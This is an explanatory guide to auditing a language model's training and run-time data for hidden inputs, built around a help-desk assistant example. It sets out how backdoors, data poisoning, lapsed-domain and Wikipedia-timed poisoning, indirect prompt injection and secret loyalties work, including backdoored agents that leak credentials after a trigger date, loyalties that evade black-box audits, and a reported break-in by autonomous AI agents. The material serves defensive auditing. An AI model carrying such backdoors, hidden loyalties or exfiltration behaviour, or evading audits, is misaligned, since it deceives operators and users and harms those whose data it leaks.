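# Auditing an AI system's training and run-time data for hidden inputs that steer its outputs

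## What hidden inputs are and where they enter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies build assistants on such models. The user normally steers an assistant by typing a request (the prompt), and the operator, the organisation that runs the assistant, steers it by writing standing instructions. The user's prompt and the operator's known instructions together form the standard interface. An assistant also takes in much other data during training and while it works, and some of that data can steer it too.

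A hidden input is any data outside the standard interface that reliably changes a system's behaviour without its users or operators knowing. "Reliably" excludes normal variation in how a system words its answers. The condition about knowledge excludes a help page that the operator loaded so that the assistant would repeat it. It also excludes a secret that an operator keeps from its users. If a shop instructs its chatbot to promote the house brand, customers may well object, but the instruction came through the standard interface and the operator can produce it on request. The definition does not depend on intent.

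A company might use an AI help-desk assistant to handle its staff's computer problems. The company downloaded a general-purpose model from another organisation and trained it further on 50,000 past tickets, each pairing an employee's question with a technician's reply. For each new question, the assistant retrieves pages from the company's help site, consults short memories it has kept about the employee, and calls tools that reset passwords or look up which laptop someone has. The IT manager knows the assistant's standing instructions by heart but has read perhaps 200 of the tickets.

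### From web text to a working assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts that text well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Nobody reads all of this text. The AI developer Anthropic points out that because it includes blogs and personal sites, anyone who publishes online may be writing training data.

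A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions well, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, each a request with a good reply. The help desk's 50,000 tickets are such a set. Large developers often get these examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, as Souly and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

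Preference training usually follows. Raters compare two replies and mark the better one. Developers use these labels either to adjust the model directly or to train an automated grader, called the reward model. The reward model scores new replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model can also contain planted rules. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, covers attacks in which a model tuned with a poisoned reward model acquired the reward model's trigger phrases. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, that outsiders could also shift a model by gaming users' thumbs-up ratings if the company trains on them.

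Developers do not have to get any of this material from people. They can have a "teacher" model write thousands of synthetic examples and train a "student" model on them. This can lead to subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from one model to another through generated data that never mentions the trait. Careful reading of the examples may not reveal it.

Training produces a file of weights, which organisations post for download, copy and train further, and somebody could alter it at each handover. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned checkpoints alongside poisoned datasets as ways to make a coding assistant run an attacker's code. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pretrained model survived both a customer's own fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a buyer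 cannot count on further training to remove them. An attacker could also replace the legitimate file with a model trained elsewhere, without poisoning any data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider one of the more worrying possibilities. Auditors are therefore interested in provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has done to it since.

When the model is run, software assembles one long document for each reply from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored memories, the conversation so far, and any passages found by searching the help site. The model continues that document. If the continuation requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the document and calls the model again. A system that works in this loop is called an agent. Run-time data is everything in the document except the user's prompt.

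Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence from the operator and a sentence from a web page both arrive as tokens in one sequence. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of smuggling commands into a database. Developers train models to give the operator's sentence more weight, but as of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that no such measure gave full protection.

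### The entry points

Someone can add a hidden input at each stage. The table shows a harmless example for each stage, as it might appear at the help desk.

| Entry point | Who can write there | A harmless hidden input |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes on the web | Hobby sites call a certain old printer "the duchess", and the assistant uses the nickname whenever that printer comes up |
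| Fine-tuning examples | Technicians, contractors, whoever exports the tickets | Replies in 300 tickets about the third-floor meeting room end with "Mind the step!", and now the assistant's do too |
| Preference labels and graders | Raters, users who click on ratings, the grader's builder | Raters liked a joke in replies about projectors, so projector questions get jokes |
| Synthetic data | The teacher model and whoever instructs it | A teacher with a taste for tea wrote examples that never mention tea; the assistant recommends tea breaks |
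| Model weights | Anyone who handles the file on its way | A previous owner trained the model to rhyme on 1 April |
| Help pages | Anyone who can edit the help site | A line in the same colour as the background asks for a smiley at the end of the answer |
| Memories | The assistant, from whatever it has read | An entry copied from a forwarded email has the assistant greet one employee in French |
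| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The description of the laptop lookup asks the assistant to name the supplier |
| Files and tool results | Whoever sends the file or fills the database | A comment in an attached log file asks for numbered steps |

The table omits the operator's standing instructions because they are part of the standard interface when the operator knows what they contain. If someone adds a line without the operator's knowledge, that line is a hidden input.

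A hidden input can also spread from one entry point to another. If the company fine-tunes again next year and includes this year's conversations, every reply in which the doctored help page produced a smiley becomes a training example, and the model can keep adding smileys after the page is gone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports a similar attack on agents, in which the attacker manipulates the environment where developers record an agent at work, and the recordings carry the bad behaviour into the fine-tuning data. Mainstream safety tools classed all the poisoned samples as benign.

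### Learned rules and instructions read on the spot

The hidden inputs in the upper five rows of the table act through the model's weights. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the model learns to produce the behaviour only when a certain condition holds, and this learned rule is called a backdoor. The condition is the trigger, which may be a phrase, a topic, a date or a person's name. The behaviour it switches on is the payload. In the meeting-room row, mention of the room is the trigger and "Mind the step!" is the payload. Some security writers prefer the word "trojan", which NIST's glossary treats as roughly a synonym for "backdoor".

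The inputs in the lower rows involve no learning and take effect when the model reads them at run time. Indirect prompt injection is the case where someone places instructions in run-time data and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. Statements that contain no instructions can also steer the model. For example, a false statement on a help page can lead it to give a false answer.

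For an auditor, the practical difference is where the evidence is. Deleting the doctored help page stops the smileys, provided nothing has copied the line into a memory. Deleting the 300 tickets after training doesn't change the model's behavior, because the rule is already in the weights and the tickets are only a record of how it got there.

A learned rule is also planted at one time and triggered at another, which causes a good deal of confusion. The trigger may arrive in an ordinary prompt. For example, an employee using the standard interface as intended might ask how to book the third-floor room and unknowingly trigger the rule. The hidden input is then not her prompt but the batch of tickets that trained the system to react to her words, perhaps a year earlier.

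Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared two kinds of trigger. They pretrained small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which carried a planted rule, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. In one version the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. In the other it was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name, which a user at that company would supply during normal work. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the unwanted command. By that generous measure, the attack on the largest model (4 billion weights) succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. On one set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned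 models never produced the command.

Two findings from that experiment should concern an auditor. First, a trigger can be ordinary text that is rare in one environment and common in another. A path containing the company's name is rare in a developer's test suite but appears everywhere on the company's own machines. This is easy to miss because NIST's glossary defines a trojan's trigger as necessarily rare in the normal operating environment, and many people therefore picture gibberish. Second, the planted rule hardly showed straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning brought the rule out, so an auditor who tested only the pretrained model would have been falsely reassured.

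Triggers can also enter through run-time data. In a report on experiments where 250 planted documents were enough to install a simple backdoor, Anthropic mentions that trigger phrases could be placed on websites that a model later retrieves. Such a page would contain no instruction, only a phrase that has no special effect on other models, so a filter that looks for commands in retrieved text would miss it.

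### Accidents

Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws without an adversary out of their catalogue, which makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but an auditor needs to look for them too. The help-desk assistant says "Mind the step!" because one conscientious technician typed it 300 times, without intending the assistant to repeat it. The result is still a trigger with a payload, and at first sight it looks the same as a planted one.

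*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended by-product of the model's knowledge of where it came from. That may be entirely right, but a deliberate version could have looked much the same from the outside, and only evidence about how the behaviour arose would tell the two apart. An accident calls for a correction to the data, while a planted input means that somebody had access, may still have it, and will probably adapt to whatever the auditor does.

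### Passwords and secret loyalties

In most of the backdoors so far, a fixed condition produces a fixed behaviour, and whoever planted the backdoor chose both. A planted preference can be much less specific. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), the same researchers' paper behind that agenda, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a government, a company or an executive at the AI developer. The agenda also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, so Grok 4 would not qualify if xAI's explanation is correct.

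Kwon and colleagues place such models along two dimensions: how widely the loyalty is active, from one narrow trigger to every conversation, and how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed output to whatever would serve the principal. A help-desk assistant that answers in verse when given a certain phrase is at the narrow end of both. An assistant that subtly favours one laptop maker whenever the question leaves room, by recommending its laptops or being slightly negative about a rival's battery, is much further along both and has no password to find. An assistant that shows this favouritism only after a certain phrase falls in between. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) uses the term "non-password" secret loyalty for the always-active favouritism and "password" secret loyalty for the kind switched on by a phrase.

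Researchers disagree about how sharply secret loyalties differ from backdoors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) treat a secret loyalty as a specific kind of backdoor, with an ordinary backdoor gradually becoming a loyalty as its activation conditions widen. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a backdoor attacker fixes the behaviour during training, whereas a loyalty attacker fixes only a goal and leaves the model to judge when and how to act. The first view fits the models that Lamerton and Roger built, which favour their principal only under specific conditions. The second seems more useful to auditors, because methods that search for a fixed link between trigger and payload may find nothing in a model without one. However, the list of people and organisations a model might plausibly be loyal to is finite, unlike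 the list of possible passwords, although checking each candidate takes far more work than trying a phrase. A loyalty activated by a password is the hardest to audit because it shows no sign until the password is entered.

### The measures and steps of an audit

A check's detection rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. If 100 of the 50,000 tickets are bad, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 bad tickets, along with 499 clean ones that someone must then read. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the hidden input present in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. Testers can examine a model's weights and internal activity in white-box testing, but only its inputs and outputs in black-box testing. Researchers score both kinds of testing on a test model, which they have given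 a known hidden behaviour.

The auditor first scopes the audit by deciding which hidden inputs would matter and how much to check. The auditor next traces the provenance of the data and the model, screens the training data for planted content, and predicts what the data would teach. The auditor then searches the model's weights and activity for triggers, tests its behaviour, and checks pages, memories, tools and other run-time data. Finally, the auditor confirms any findings.

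## Deciding what to look for and how much to check

An auditor can rarely inspect every entry point. The company with the help-desk assistant can hand over its 50,000 tickets, its standing instructions and a year of logs, but it downloaded the underlying model and knows little about the model's training data. Scoping therefore starts with a list of what the auditor can access, because that determines which checks are possible.

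| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training code | Read and screen examples, trace a strange reply back to them, retrain without a suspect batch | Rules already present in a downloaded model; everything the system reads at run time |
| Weights, plus a clean base model (the model before fine-tuning) | Compare the two models, inspect internal activity, generate replies without limit | Which examples caused a difference; rules that the base model also carries |
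| Programming interface only | Send prompts and read replies | Any behaviour whose trigger the auditor fails to hit on |
| Run-time logs | See which pages, memories and tool calls went in and out | Triggers that have not come up yet |

The word "clean" in the second row may not be accurate. If the assistant inherited a bad rule from the model that the company downloaded, comparing the two models won't reveal the rule, because both have it.

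In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built test agents that work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then send the user's credentials to an outsider while also doing the requested task. Someone who only runs such an agent can monitor its tool calls. The monitor they recommend caught every copy of the single payload they tried, but also flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. Someone with the weights can increase the randomness of the agent's replies and check whether it makes the malicious call without the trigger. A third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a harmless model trained by the same recipe, which is feasible for a site that distributes models but not for an ordinary customer. Alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from the harmless ones.

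An auditor with access only to the programming interface is in the weakest position. Lamerton and Roger tested their secretly loyal models, which favour one politician, with five black-box techniques and gave the tester more information each round. The detection rate was 0% for every technique and model when the tester knew only that secret loyalties exist, and still 0% when the tester knew the condition that activates this one. Once the tester knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of replies revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and technique (30 replies per combination). By contrast, an AI monitor that read samples of 100 training conversations identified planted ones, although its precision fell as their share fell. An auditor who is offered only the interface should argue for access to the data or the weights before starting, since more prompts will probably not compensate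 for the lack of it.

### Writing down the suspicion and the stopping rule

The politician's name made the difference in that experiment, so it helps to write down suspicions as specifically as possible. If testers suspect that the assistant recommends one particular laptop maker when the employee leaves the choice open, they know which questions to ask, which rival makers to swap in and what reply would count as a hit. They would have nothing to try if they suspected only that the assistant may have a hidden loyalty.

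Auditors also need to decide in advance what counts as a hit. In the last round of their tests, Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditing agent both the politician's name and the activation condition. Human annotators saw loyal behaviour in 40% of the agent's 20 conversations with the smallest trained model. The same model without the loyalty training produced loyal-looking replies in 70%. A tester with no clean model for comparison could easily have concluded that a model had been trained to be loyal when it had not.

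A written list also records the checks that found nothing. If an auditor checks 50 companies and politicians with a test that has a 2% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Someone who reads about a single hit but not the other 49 checks will take it far too seriously.

The stopping rule sets how many items the auditor will read, how many times to try each prompt, and when to end the search. An auditor who keeps testing until something turns up will eventually flag a clean model by mistake. Stopping at the first finding may leave a second backdoor in place. For the help desk, a reasonable rule might be to read 3,000 random tickets, put 400 prepared questions to both the assistant and its base model, and finish the plan even after finding something. If something unexpected turns up, the auditor can add it to the list with a date and test it on fresh tickets.

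Hu and colleagues measured a 10.5% success rate for their rare trigger, but they counted a request as a success if any of 32 tries produced a hit. The success rate for single tries was only 1.8%. If every try had had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have produced a hit. The successes evidently clustered on certain requests, while most requests never worked. An auditor who can run only a fixed number of tries should therefore spread them over many different requests and repeat each one only a few times.

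### The 250-document experiment

How many tickets or web pages to read depends on how few bad ones can do damage. Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of planted text, so the threat seemed remote. In 2025, Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning.

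The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

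Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as visible damage.

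The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. The effect was similar across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in.

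In a series of experiments that used less compute, the researchers taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger, varying the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. They repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. They fitted a curve to these results, on which a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples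 required by about five, but they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the number of poisoned examples required rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights. In the Llama runs, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor.

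The researchers acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of simple behaviours and did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into a product. A small test suggested that it might not. When they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training cut it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-weight model. But the test favoured the defence, because the new training directly opposed the behaviour they had planted, and a real developer would not know what to oppose. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get past safety training than ones that produce gibberish.

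An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.13% of comments injected into web pages would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to inject comments into roughly 190,000 pages for 250 documents to survive, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

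### What later experiments changed

Experiments in 2026 mostly support the idea that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the data, but not that 250 items is a universal figure.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No attack took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance, and a developer watching the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) would not have noticed. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point finished with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

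Hu and colleagues needed far more poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in agents that went through a full course of clean training after pretraining. In one run, about 500,000 documents with the rare trigger led to the unwanted command on 20% of requests. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rate was 1.4%, even when a request counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. That was also a single run, and an intermediate number of documents gave a slightly lower rate, so the exact figure means little. A backdoor that makes an agent act and survives further training seems much harder to plant than one that makes a model output gibberish.

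Complexity probably explains part of the gap. Lamerton and Roger found that an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger took hold in under 1,000 samples, while the loyalty to a politician did so much more slowly under matched conditions. Subtler behaviours may therefore leave more evidence in the data, which would help auditors a little.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with any fixed number: a small set of poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor alone but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Poisoned examples alone don't establish which of their shared features is the trigger. Clean examples help isolate it by ruling out features that don't affect the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored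 models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a handful of odd tickets just because there are few of them, or because a model trained on them alone is harmless.

Auditors can reasonably plan on the assumption that an attacker could plant a crude backdoor with as few as 250 documents in pretraining or 50 examples in fine-tuning, but even fewer might be enough.

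### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a dataset is bad. One randomly drawn item is clean with probability 1 − f, and n items are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one bad item is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of including at least one bad example, the sample size n must be roughly 3 divided by f, the share of examples that are bad. If 1% of a fine-tuning set is bad, about 300 random examples are enough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of small add-on files that modify a model, found that a backdoor became reliable once 4.2% of the training examples were poisoned. At that share, about 70 random examples would be enough.

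Pretraining is another matter. If 0.00016% of documents are bad, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.6% chance of containing even one. A 95% chance takes about 1.9 million documents, and at a minute each that is more than fifteen years of full-time reading. (The published 0.00016% is a share of tokens. Using it as a share of documents is only an illustration, and it would be exact only if the planted documents were of average length.)

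An attacker needs roughly the same number of bad items however large the dataset is, so their share shrinks as the dataset grows. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 planted documents, an auditor must read about 1.2% of the corpus, whatever its size. For 50,000 tickets, that is 600, or about a week's work. The help-desk plan sets the number at 3,000 because it allows for as few as 50 bad tickets.

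Sampling a bad item helps only if the reader recognises it. The IT manager who has read 200 tickets had a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the 300 that end with "Mind the step!", but presumably would have taken it for politeness. If readers recognise only half of the bad items they see, the sample has to be twice as large to give the same chance of catching one.

The formula also assumes random draws from the whole dataset. Planted items often come from one source, such as a contractor or website, and may be common within it. If 250 planted pages are all on one site of 1,000 pages, checking 11 random pages from that site gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling each source separately can therefore work where sampling the whole dataset cannot, if somebody recorded the sources and there are not too many of them.

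### The sampling rule in China's standard

At least one government has set minimum sample sizes and pass rates in a standard. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) in April 2025, and it took effect that November. For each type of training data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They also check at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of that portion must pass. Developers must also sample each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

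That phrase covers 29 listed risks, including incitement, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy breaches. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English text of that document, already defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples free of 31 listed risks.

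A sample of 4,000 items is a sensible size for finding widespread problems of this sort. It measures a failure rate of around 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points, and a dataset in which 5% of items are bad would pass the manual check only about once in 500 attempts. The sample would expose a careless supplier, a mislabelled batch or a site full of private addresses. The fixed sample size and pass mark also work as a stopping rule, because an assessor who follows them cannot keep drawing items until the result suits the developer.

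The same check is almost useless against a few hundred planted documents. A dataset can pass with 160 bad items among the 4,000 sampled, so it would still pass if the sample happened to include a few planted documents. The software check covers more text. If a corpus the size of the one Souly and colleagues used for their largest model contained 250 planted documents, a random tenth would include about 25. But keyword lists and classifiers for illegal content are not designed to flag such documents, and even if they did, 25 failures among some 15 million documents would barely change the pass rate.

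A separate clause of the Chinese standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. Assessors judge compliance from the developer's technical plans and records. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer with a poor detection method could presumably pass if its paperwork is good.

### How many alarms will be false

Rarity is also a problem when checking whole models. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, of which 5 contain a backdoor, with a scanner that has an 88% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate. These figures are invented, but a vendor could advertise such rates as good. On average, the scanner flags 4.4 of the 5 bad models and about 20 of the 995 clean ones, so only about 18% of its roughly 24 alarms are correct. There is also a 47% chance that it misses at least one of the five bad models.

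The same scanner looks far better in a test where half the models are backdoored. Out of 1,000 models, it would then raise 440 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right. An auditor should take the detection and false-alarm rates from such a test and recalculate that percentage with a realistic guess at how many models are backdoored. The rates may also be imprecise. If the 2% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm among 50 clean models, the true rate could be below 0.1% or above 10%, and at 10% the company would have about 100 false alarms.

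An auditor can check a scanner's advertised detection rate by running it on models with known triggers. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models made partly for this purpose. Their developers added harmless three-word Latin triggers to the pretraining data, and these triggers switch the models' output to French or German. If a scanner misses them, there is little reason to trust it to find unknown triggers.

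Run-time monitors produce false alarms every day. If the help-desk assistant makes 2,000 legitimate tool calls a day, the 1.73% false-positive rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured would produce about 35 false alarms, and on nearly all days there would be no true ones. Staff who have to review that many false alarms every day soon stop reading them.

A second check on the flagged items helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the company tested its 24 flagged models with another method that had the same two rates, and the two methods' errors were independent, about 4 true alarms and fewer than one false alarm would remain. A second scanner that looks for the same sign in the weights as the first would remove far fewer false alarms, since it would tend to flag the same clean models. The company therefore has to budget for 24 investigations to find four or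 five backdoors, and decide before the scan whether its staff may keep using a flagged model while it is being investigated.

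## Checking where the training data and the model came from

Sampling by source requires a record of the sources. At the help desk, that record consists of a file named "tickets_final_2" and whatever the administrator who exported it remembers. A provenance check replaces memory with a record that other people can test. The auditor works in this order:

1. List every source that fed the model, including the downloaded model and any text that another model wrote.
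2. Record who could write to each source, and between which dates. For the tickets, that means every technician with an account, the administrator who ran the export, and anyone who could edit the file afterwards.
3. Fix each file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that comes out completely different if even one character changes. Put the hashes in a manifest, a list that gives each file's name, source, date and hash.
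4. Compute the hashes again when training starts, on the machine that does the training, and stop if one differs.
5. Log every later transformation, such as removing duplicates or converting the format, with the hash of the file that went in, the hash of the file that came out and the version of the script.

The log is necessary because harmless processing changes a hash just as tampering does. If the company removes employees' names from the tickets, the cleaned file no longer matches the manifest. An auditor can rerun the logged script on the original file and check whether the output has the logged hash.

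The manifest also needs protection, because anyone who can edit both it and the tickets can change the tickets and update the manifest to match. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, but anyone can check with the matching public key. Signing the manifest protects it as long as the person who holds the secret key can't edit the tickets.

### Sources that the first list misses

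The company's first list would probably include only the tickets and the downloaded model. It might later find that the IT team also added synthetic tickets and some public examples, paid a contractor to rate replies, and trained on recordings of the assistant in use.

| Source | Who could influence it | What to record besides the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tickets | The teacher model's builder; whoever wrote its prompts | The teacher's exact version, its base model and the prompts |
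| Ratings of replies | Individual raters at the contractor | A rater number for each label; the raters' instructions |
| Recorded sessions | Employees; the author of every page, email or tool result that the assistant read | Those pages and results, as the assistant received them |
| Public fine-tuning examples | Anyone whose contribution the project accepted | The contributor and date of each example |
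| The downloaded model | Its publisher, the publishers of any models it descends from, the hosting site | Its ancestry; the code and prompt templates that came with it |

The record should name the teacher's base model because of subliminal learning. Banerjee, in a separate essay on AI integrity, notes that the effect works only when teacher and student share a base model. An auditor who knows both base models can therefore tell whether subliminal learning is a concern, which hashing the synthetic tickets would not show.

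Public examples are easy to overlook because they seem like a tool rather than data. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The inventory for an agent has to cover even more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as parts of the supply chain.

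Some of this history will be impossible to recover. For example, the contractor may not have kept rater numbers. The auditor should then write "unknown" in the record, because a guess that looks like a fact will mislead later readers. The auditor should also sample that source more heavily.

### Datasets that consist of links

Some training datasets are mostly lists of where to download the data. LAION-400M, a well-known dataset for image models, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption. Storing and sharing the images would have been expensive and legally awkward, so everyone who uses the list downloads them separately, and the images may have changed since the list was made.

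When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, an outsider can change what it contains by buying lapsed domain names. Domains lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one decides what its old addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

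The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned only error messages from them, and logged the incoming requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

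The researchers also looked for real attacks. About 183 million of the LAION-400M images had changed by August 2022, but nothing looked malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. Apparently nobody had carried out such an attack, even though it was cheap and practical.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each image alongside its address. The downloading program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This catches every replaced image, however small the change, but it also discards every image that a website has since resized or compressed. They measured this on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless,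 and a team that loses that much data will be tempted to switch the check off. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes this check.

A company can avoid the problem by downloading the pages once, storing them and hashing its own copy. It can then require an exact match from then on, because the stored copy should not change.

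Even then, the hash protects only the data as the company received it. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that snapshot. Everyone who used the snapshot would still compute the correct hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and rate limits would have stopped an attacker long before that. They suggested holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' later corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors revert in time from 50% to 90%. An auditor can later check whether editors soon reverted the version of an article that ended up in the corpus.

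The maintainers' response was mixed. Six of the datasets now come with hashes of their images, and the most popular downloading program gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had published their warning, came without hashes. An earlier LAION release had hashes only of each address and caption, which could not be used to detect a swapped image. Two older datasets of faces had proper hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

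*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the same omission in newer software, found in September 2026. Four major coding agents fetched plugins by the hash of a reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched that hash. For step 4, an auditor should therefore ask for the log of a failed check. If nobody has one, changing a character in a test copy and starting training will show whether the check works.

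### Downloaded models and the July 2026 break-in

The help desk's biggest unknown is its downloaded model. Many companies get their models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, allowing it to run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

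The company reported that it had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. It reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company later found no unauthorised change to its code and no unauthorised package among those it shipped, but points out that this does not mean the intruders lacked write access.

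A customer that hashed its model in June could check within minutes whether the file had changed by downloading it again and comparing hashes. A customer that first downloaded the model in August would need an earlier hash from the publisher or from someone who got the file before the break-in. Hashing every download on arrival takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

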